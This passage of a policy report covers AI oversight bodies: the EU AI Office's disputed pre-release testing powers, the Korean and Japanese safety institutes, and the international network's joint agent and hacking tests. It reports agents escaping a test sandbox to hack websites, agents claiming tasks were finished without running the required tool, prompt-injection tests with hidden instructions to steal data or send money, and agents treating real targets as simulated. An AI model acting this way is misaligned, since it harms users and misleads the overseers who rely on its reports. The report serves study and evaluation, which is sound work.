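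Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He traces this to the act's origins in product law, which is organised around the moment a company puts something on sale, whereas an agent that hacks a company was not sold to that company.

### What the boundary means for testing

The same dispute affects the Office's right to see a model early. Article 92 gives it access to general-purpose models, but the definition of those models excludes ones still under development. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is correct if the wide reading holds. Under the narrow reading, the Office can demand a model's weights only after the model's public release, and a developer could legally refuse a request for early testing.

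The status of a model such as Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, would be especially open to dispute. The Office would say that supplying a model to a European partner puts it on the market, while a developer might call the same arrangement a research trial. Such models can be the most dangerous in existence, which is often why developers restrict access to them.

The Commission can take interim measures to keep a model from becoming available on the market, but only if there is an apparent breach of the act. If developers have no duties before release, there is little they could breach before then. The Commission wrote the rules on interim measures itself in July 2026 and cannot use them to extend a law that Parliament and the member states adopted.

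Even an undisputed power to recall a model might not prevent another accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. Pandit would rather the Office check whether companies are keeping their promises in the code, and perhaps require them to restrict agents' internet access until they fix their safety problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so this approach might work even while lawyers argue about the exemption. If a company refused, the Office might still have to use its powers under the act.

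### How much time the wording saved and cost

The flexible definition of systemic risk has worked well so far. Drafting of the act began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when few legislators were thinking about agents that break out of a test and hack a website. The definition still covers loss of control, so the Office could ask more than 30 developers about their sandboxes without waiting for a new law. Two members of the US Congress responded to the same breach by introducing a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their largest models.

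It is harder to say how much the disputed boundary has delayed enforcement. About four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report that formal cases were near. Some of that time was unavoidable, because the Office had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days and needed answers before it could accuse anyone. The pace is also fairly normal for the Commission. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the main duties taking effect, and that its early cases produced no fines in their first year.

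There is no record of officials delaying a request because they were unsure whether the act covered testing. The Office's small staff and its preference for talks are at least as likely to have slowed them down. The year in which developers had duties but the Office had no powers probably caused more delay than the unclear wording. The RubyGems, German wiki and Hugging Face incidents all happened that year, and nobody could have fined OpenAI at the time for reporting them late.

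The boundary may have done more damage to reporting. A company that believes its test is exempt has no reason to report an accident to the Office, and the Office cannot ask about an accident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's unreported incident in May fits this pattern, although the company may have overlooked the duty or judged the incident too minor. A court challenge could do greater harm later. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the company can challenge the decision in court, and article 2(8) would be an obvious ground. Other developers might then wait for the judgment before accepting that they have to report accidents during tests.

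The Commission could have reduced this risk earlier. In December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face breach, Pistillo described the treatment of internal models as an open question. California had already addressed this in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Küsters suggests that the Commission use guidance or the code of practice to explain how developers should report accidents before release. Guidance would not bind a court, but the Commission could issue it much faster than Parliament and the member states could amend the act.

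## Japan, South Korea, Canada and other institutes, and their international network

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has its own article in a national law, which the British and American bodies lack. By spring 2026 it had tested 42 models but had published almost none of the results. Japan's institute mainly writes guides, works on standards and shares information, so it is unlikely to have tested many models. Both institutes belong to an international network that ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025, mostly on models that anyone can download. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now writes guidance on how to test models.

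### South Korea: a statute and 42 tests

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a research body under the science ministry, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). It started work without a statute. The National Assembly passed the country's AI law a month later, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, and the law took effect in January 2026.

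Article 12 of the law covers the institute. Smart City Korea (2024), a government website, describes it as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the dangers of AI. That description could cover anything from a faulty self-driving car to a biological weapon. The staff have narrowed the remit themselves and, according to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment*, draw on international discussions to choose risks that need managing at national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or models that could evade human oversight.

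A minister cannot repeal article 12, so the institute's mandate is more stable than those in London and Washington. But the law may not have made the institute stronger. The Ministry of Science and ICT's (2026) list of articles puts developers' safety duties, official investigations and fines under separate headings from the institute. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, told ZDNet Korea that it would publish future results as fully as possible unless the company objected. Because companies can veto publication, the institute probably depends on their goodwill.

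The law also has an exact threshold that is hard to verify. Some of its duties depend on whether a model's training took 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, reported in June that no model yet had to comply and that officials would need developers' cooperation to check the count. Officials may therefore have to accept a company's own figure.

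In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested over the previous 16 months. The list included the subjects of the tests but no scores. The main exception to this secrecy was Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao, which the institute had tested with a national telecommunications standards association. The total is close to the US centre's "more than 40" evaluations, but neither number shows how thorough the tests were.

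The institute's first detailed report came out on 15 June. It described tests, run with Singapore's institute, of whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office tasks. Agents that were good at their tasks still looked up or passed on sensitive information they should have protected. Some reported that a job was finished when they hadn't run the tool it required. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent could learn which problems to watch for but couldn't tell which products to avoid.

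ZDNet Korea reports that people in the industry thought the earlier secrecy came from the institute's reluctance to show how Korean models compared with the leading foreign ones. This is plausible, since the science ministry oversees the institute and also leads a project to develop Korean models, so a bad score could embarrass the ministry. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad among the institute's aims. The US centre has the same kind of conflict, and an article in a statute does not remove it.

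### South Korea's agreements with developers

South Korea made agreements with three leading developers in 2026.

| Developer | Korean signatory | Announced subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (April) | Science ministry | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI (17 June) | The institute | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk subjects; joint tests using the institute's Korean-language data |
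| Anthropic (18 June) | Science ministry | Red teaming of agents; safety and misuse risks in Korean; cybersecurity |

The announced subjects do not include a right to test models before release. The two sides of the OpenAI agreement still had to hold a working meeting to settle the details, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (김, 2026) describes the Anthropic agreement as a follow-up to February talks between the company's chief executive and a Korean deputy prime minister.

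The institute can offer its own Korean test data in return. Developers based in California may know little about how well their safeguards work in Korean, so the institute has a reason to be included even though it doesn't have Britain's budget for attacking safeguards. But this kind of expertise is much more useful for finding out how a model treats Korean users than for finding out whether an unreleased model can break into a network.

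### Japan: clear roles and a flexible scope

Japan also has an AI law, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies (2025). Its four chapters cover general principles, basic policies, a national AI plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters, but none is about the safety institute.

The institute's director, Akiko Murakami (村上, 2026), in *JAI-Trust*, described its purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She listed three roles:

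- acting as a hub for information on AI safety, so that trustworthy products spread
- working on international standards, partly to make Japanese industry more competitive
- collecting and sharing information early enough to prevent AI from harming people or national security.

Murakami also said that the institute sets its scope flexibly, while watching developments in Japan and abroad, within a field that includes governance, AI systems, content, data and AI's effects on society. This scope is very vague. The three roles are much clearer, but the institute can perform all of them without access to an unreleased model.

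AISI Japan's output matches its roles. According to its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a paper on the Cabinet Office's website, the institute expanded two guides, on what to evaluate and how to run red teaming, and released a testing tool with datasets as open-source software. A task force of officials and companies is discussing how to improve the tool. AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) groups its main actions under testing methods and guides, rules and standards, international work, and outreach to industry and society. The report has no separate heading for tests of particular frontier models.

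A Japanese hospital can use the guides and the tool to check a chatbot before buying it, so this work may prevent more everyday harm than another test of a leading model would, but it gives the Japanese government less warning of what the next leading model will be able to do. The institute has a link to at least one frontier developer, OpenAI, which signed an agreement with it before signing the Korean one. It is also building a benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan, which is the project Murakami was presenting.

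### Canada, Singapore, France, Australia and India

The reports on the network's joint tests record who did which job, which allows a rough comparison of the other institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through all three tests and noted each member's part in the design and whether it ran any models. The comparison covers only the institutes' joint work, not their legal basis, their budgets or any private agreements with developers.

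| Country | Part in the joint tests | Topic of its 2026 paper for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led or co-led all three exercises and ran models in each | How to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in the second and third exercises | None listed |
| France | Contributed a hacking benchmark and agent tasks; ran its own variations in the third exercise | What to test first when time and money are short |
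| Canada | Translated, marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi results; no record of running models | What testers should publish and what they should withhold |
| India | Not a member | None |

The papers come from UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French body is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

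Singapore has done a lot of testing for its size, much of it on languages that large developers may neglect. Its media regulator ran a red-teaming challenge in which people got past models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Since the network began, Singapore's institute has supplied Moonshot, the platform on which it ran most of the shared language tests.

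Canada's record is harder to explain. Canada is a rich country, and its researchers analysed two languages and helped study the results of the hacking tests, but Adan and colleagues found no sign that it ran a model in any exercise. They caution that the documents cannot show whether Canada chose that role or had to accept it. Canada may also have run models that the reports don't mention, since they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

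### Does a modest remit explain a thin record?

The Japanese institute's remit explains its limited frontier testing better than vagueness does. Its job is to coordinate, advise and write guidance, and it has done those things. Nobody has reported an argument over whether its flexible scope allowed a particular test. If the government wanted more frontier testing, it would have to add that task and pay for it, not just define the existing tasks more clearly.

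South Korea's institute is different because it has a clear job of evaluating models and has evaluated dozens. The public record was thin because the institute kept its results private. It changed this policy a few months after the law took effect, but ZDNet Korea links the change to doubts about what the institute was achieving, not to the law. A duty to publish would have helped more than a clearer definition of safety.

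Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes have more direct access to information because frontier developers work in their jurisdictions. An institute in Ottawa or Canberra has fewer ways to put pressure on a company in San Francisco, however its remit is worded. Where developers are based could therefore explain part of the difference in testing records that might look like a difference in ambition.

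### A network without obligations

Ten institutes and offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In their mission statement, they set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and including countries at all levels of development.

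Each priority in the statement contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". For example, members planned to share their domestic test results "as appropriate" and to agree on how to interpret tests "where appropriate". The statement also limited the joint work to what each member's mandate allowed. It set no minimum contribution and did not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice each member decides for itself.

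This wording was probably necessary to get ten governments to sign. The EU's office was preparing to enforce a law, while the British and American institutes depended on companies' goodwill and could have had to break promises to developers if they had a firm duty to share results. But the wording also gave members few commitments that would keep them working together when politics changed. According to slides from Korea AISI, the US chaired the network at its launch, but after the Paris AI summit in February 2025 the chair was undecided until July.

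### Three joint tests

The network's members have published three joint exercises. They were meant mainly to improve testing methods, and their scores are now old.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Much better results in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025, languages and hacking | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | An automated marker disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers |
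| July 2025, agents | Singapore; UK for hacking | Anonymous: one closed and one open model as agents for fraud and data leaks, two open models for hacking | Agents did badly in every language |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which testers gave the models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Models sometimes gave a warning but still included part of the harmful instructions. An automated marker that checks for a warning or a refusal could easily score such an answer as safe. The marker's scores differed from those of human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages.

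Without automated marking, someone who speaks the language has to read every answer, which is a practical problem for any institute with a small staff.

### The exercise on agents

Nine of the ten members, all except the US, took part in the third exercise. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the hacking tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail.

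To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. In the leak tests, some requests were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as sending a document to a contact who shares a name with somebody else. The tools were all simulated, so the agents could not actually send money or leak data.

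Two other models judged what the agents did, and then people who knew the languages judged it too. By the human judgements, the larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open model passed about 23%. The highest pass rate for any language was about 57%. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, some pass rates had reached about 99%.

These scores count an agent as failing if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools to complete one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in this way. The 46% score therefore understates how often the better agent avoided doing harm. It may also overstate the agent's safety, because an agent that can't complete a fraud today might be able to after an upgrade.

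The judging models' ratings differed from the human reviewers' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. One model's assessment noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. The disagreements were generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The testers also saw agents treat the exercise as make-believe. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. They found few such cases, at least two in English for one model and five for the other. A year later, agents in the UK institute's own tests described real targets as simulated, with much more serious results.

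### What the hacking tests found

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. To find out how much a score depends on the test setup, they changed one setting at a time, such as how random the model's choices were, how much text it could process, how many attempts it had and which tools it could use. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the records of what the agents did.

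The choice of challenges made the biggest difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. More randomness lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) produced almost no extra successes. One model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder set, but mostly by repeating unproductive approaches.

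The result on text limits has not held for newer agents. The UK institute later found that they do score higher with more computing power, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* had warned in 2025 that the result might not hold for more capable models. If a law had fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens based on this exercise, testers might now be underestimating the models they examine. Officials have good reason to keep the rules easy to change, at least for testing methods.

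The same summary reports that agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but some of the failures may have been due more to the testers' computers than to the agents' abilities.

### Who ran the tests

Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten new tasks for the exercise on agents, covering phishing, impersonation and other fraud. Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the marking rules. Adan and colleagues see a pattern in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools, while others contributed languages and tasks without controlling their use. Kenya could add a risk that matters to Kenyans to the test, but there is no record that it could have repeated the test alone.

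India's position was even weaker, because the network tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. The automated judges were especially unreliable in both languages, and the people best placed to notice the mistakes had the least control over the test.

This criticism tends to overlook the advantages of central testing. If nine institutes each use a slightly different set-up, nobody can tell whether a low score in Farsi comes from the language or from the set-up. Central testing also costs less. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, which would still allow the others to use common rules. Their record of the exercises shows that this division is possible, since France, South Korea and Australia ran their own variations alongside the main tests.

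### Why the network used open models

Every model the network named in its first two exercises has downloadable weights. Such models suit a group of governments because each institute can run an identical copy on its own computers without asking a company for permission, and the company cannot change the model during testing. France ran its variation of the agent tests on a model it hosted itself.

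Seah and colleagues chose the models for the fraud and leak tests to vary in size and in whether the weights were open, and used a closed model as one of the two agents. They do not give confidentiality as their reason, but it probably still limited the network's choice. An unreleased model would have been far harder to use, because a developer that trusts one government with it may not want nine others to have it.

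The joint exercises could not provide any warning about a model before its release. Members learned how to test from them, and can apply those skills separately to more dangerous models.

### What members can tell each other

The developers' agreements with the British and American institutes are mostly private, so outsiders do not know exactly what the institutes may pass on. Thurnherr proposes that information should go to the whole network by default if it reveals nothing proprietary and would be harmless if leaked, and that the most sensitive material should stay out of the network.

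| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software | Detailed testing methods | A model before its release |
| Ways of managing risk | Early research results and risk forecasts | Test results before the model's release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after the model's release | Weights and trade secrets |
| Lessons on running an institute | | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

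The argument depends on the institutes having weak mandates. An institute that cannot compel a company to share a model will lose access if it shares the company's secrets too widely. Thurnherr accepts that this could change if the institutes gained legal powers. The institutes would still need to protect secrets, but a company could no longer respond to a leak by withdrawing access.

Withholding findings also carries risks. If the UK institute finds before a release that a model can attack hospital networks, hospitals in Canada and Kenya will face the same danger on launch day. Under Thurnherr's rule, the British testers would not tell the whole network beforehand, although they might tell a trusted ally. The rule protects the pre-release access that makes such warnings possible, but it disadvantages members that have no access of their own.

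Some test results are dangerous to publish, whoever owns them. The Canadian institute's paper recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding test questions on weapons and hacking, along with details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing the questions could also ruin the test. South Korea, by contrast, releases the findings but hides the models' names, which protects the company. Findings released this way are useful to researchers but much less so to customers.

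### A new name and a narrower programme

The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK took over as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American bodies had already dropped from theirs. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and presented trustworthy measurement as a way to get more people to use AI.

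The network kept its ten members and continued to work on evaluation, but the rest of its original programme has become less visible. According to the Korean slides, it launched with three strands of work: the risks of AI-generated content, testing, and assessing the risks of advanced systems. Its joint publications in 2026 are about how to evaluate models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing early in the year, and the members completed their first full guide in Seoul in July.

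The guide is for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, keep two evaluations comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record what happened. The members plan to cover agents next.

The network seems to have stopped joint testing, at least in public. Adan and colleagues looked for exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The network's change of name may have had little to do with this. The US had already missed the third exercise before the change, and a "measurement" network could run a joint test as easily as a "safety" network. Politics in Washington may have contributed to both the new name and the apparent end of joint testing, but there is no direct evidence of this.

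The members still test together in smaller groups. Two institutes can agree on confidentiality and timing far more easily than ten can. South Korea and Singapore published their study of data leaks in June 2026, and the British and American bodies assessed Kimi K3 in July. The AI Security Institute also lists a May agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on testing practices and share research. In October, about 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, according to 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).
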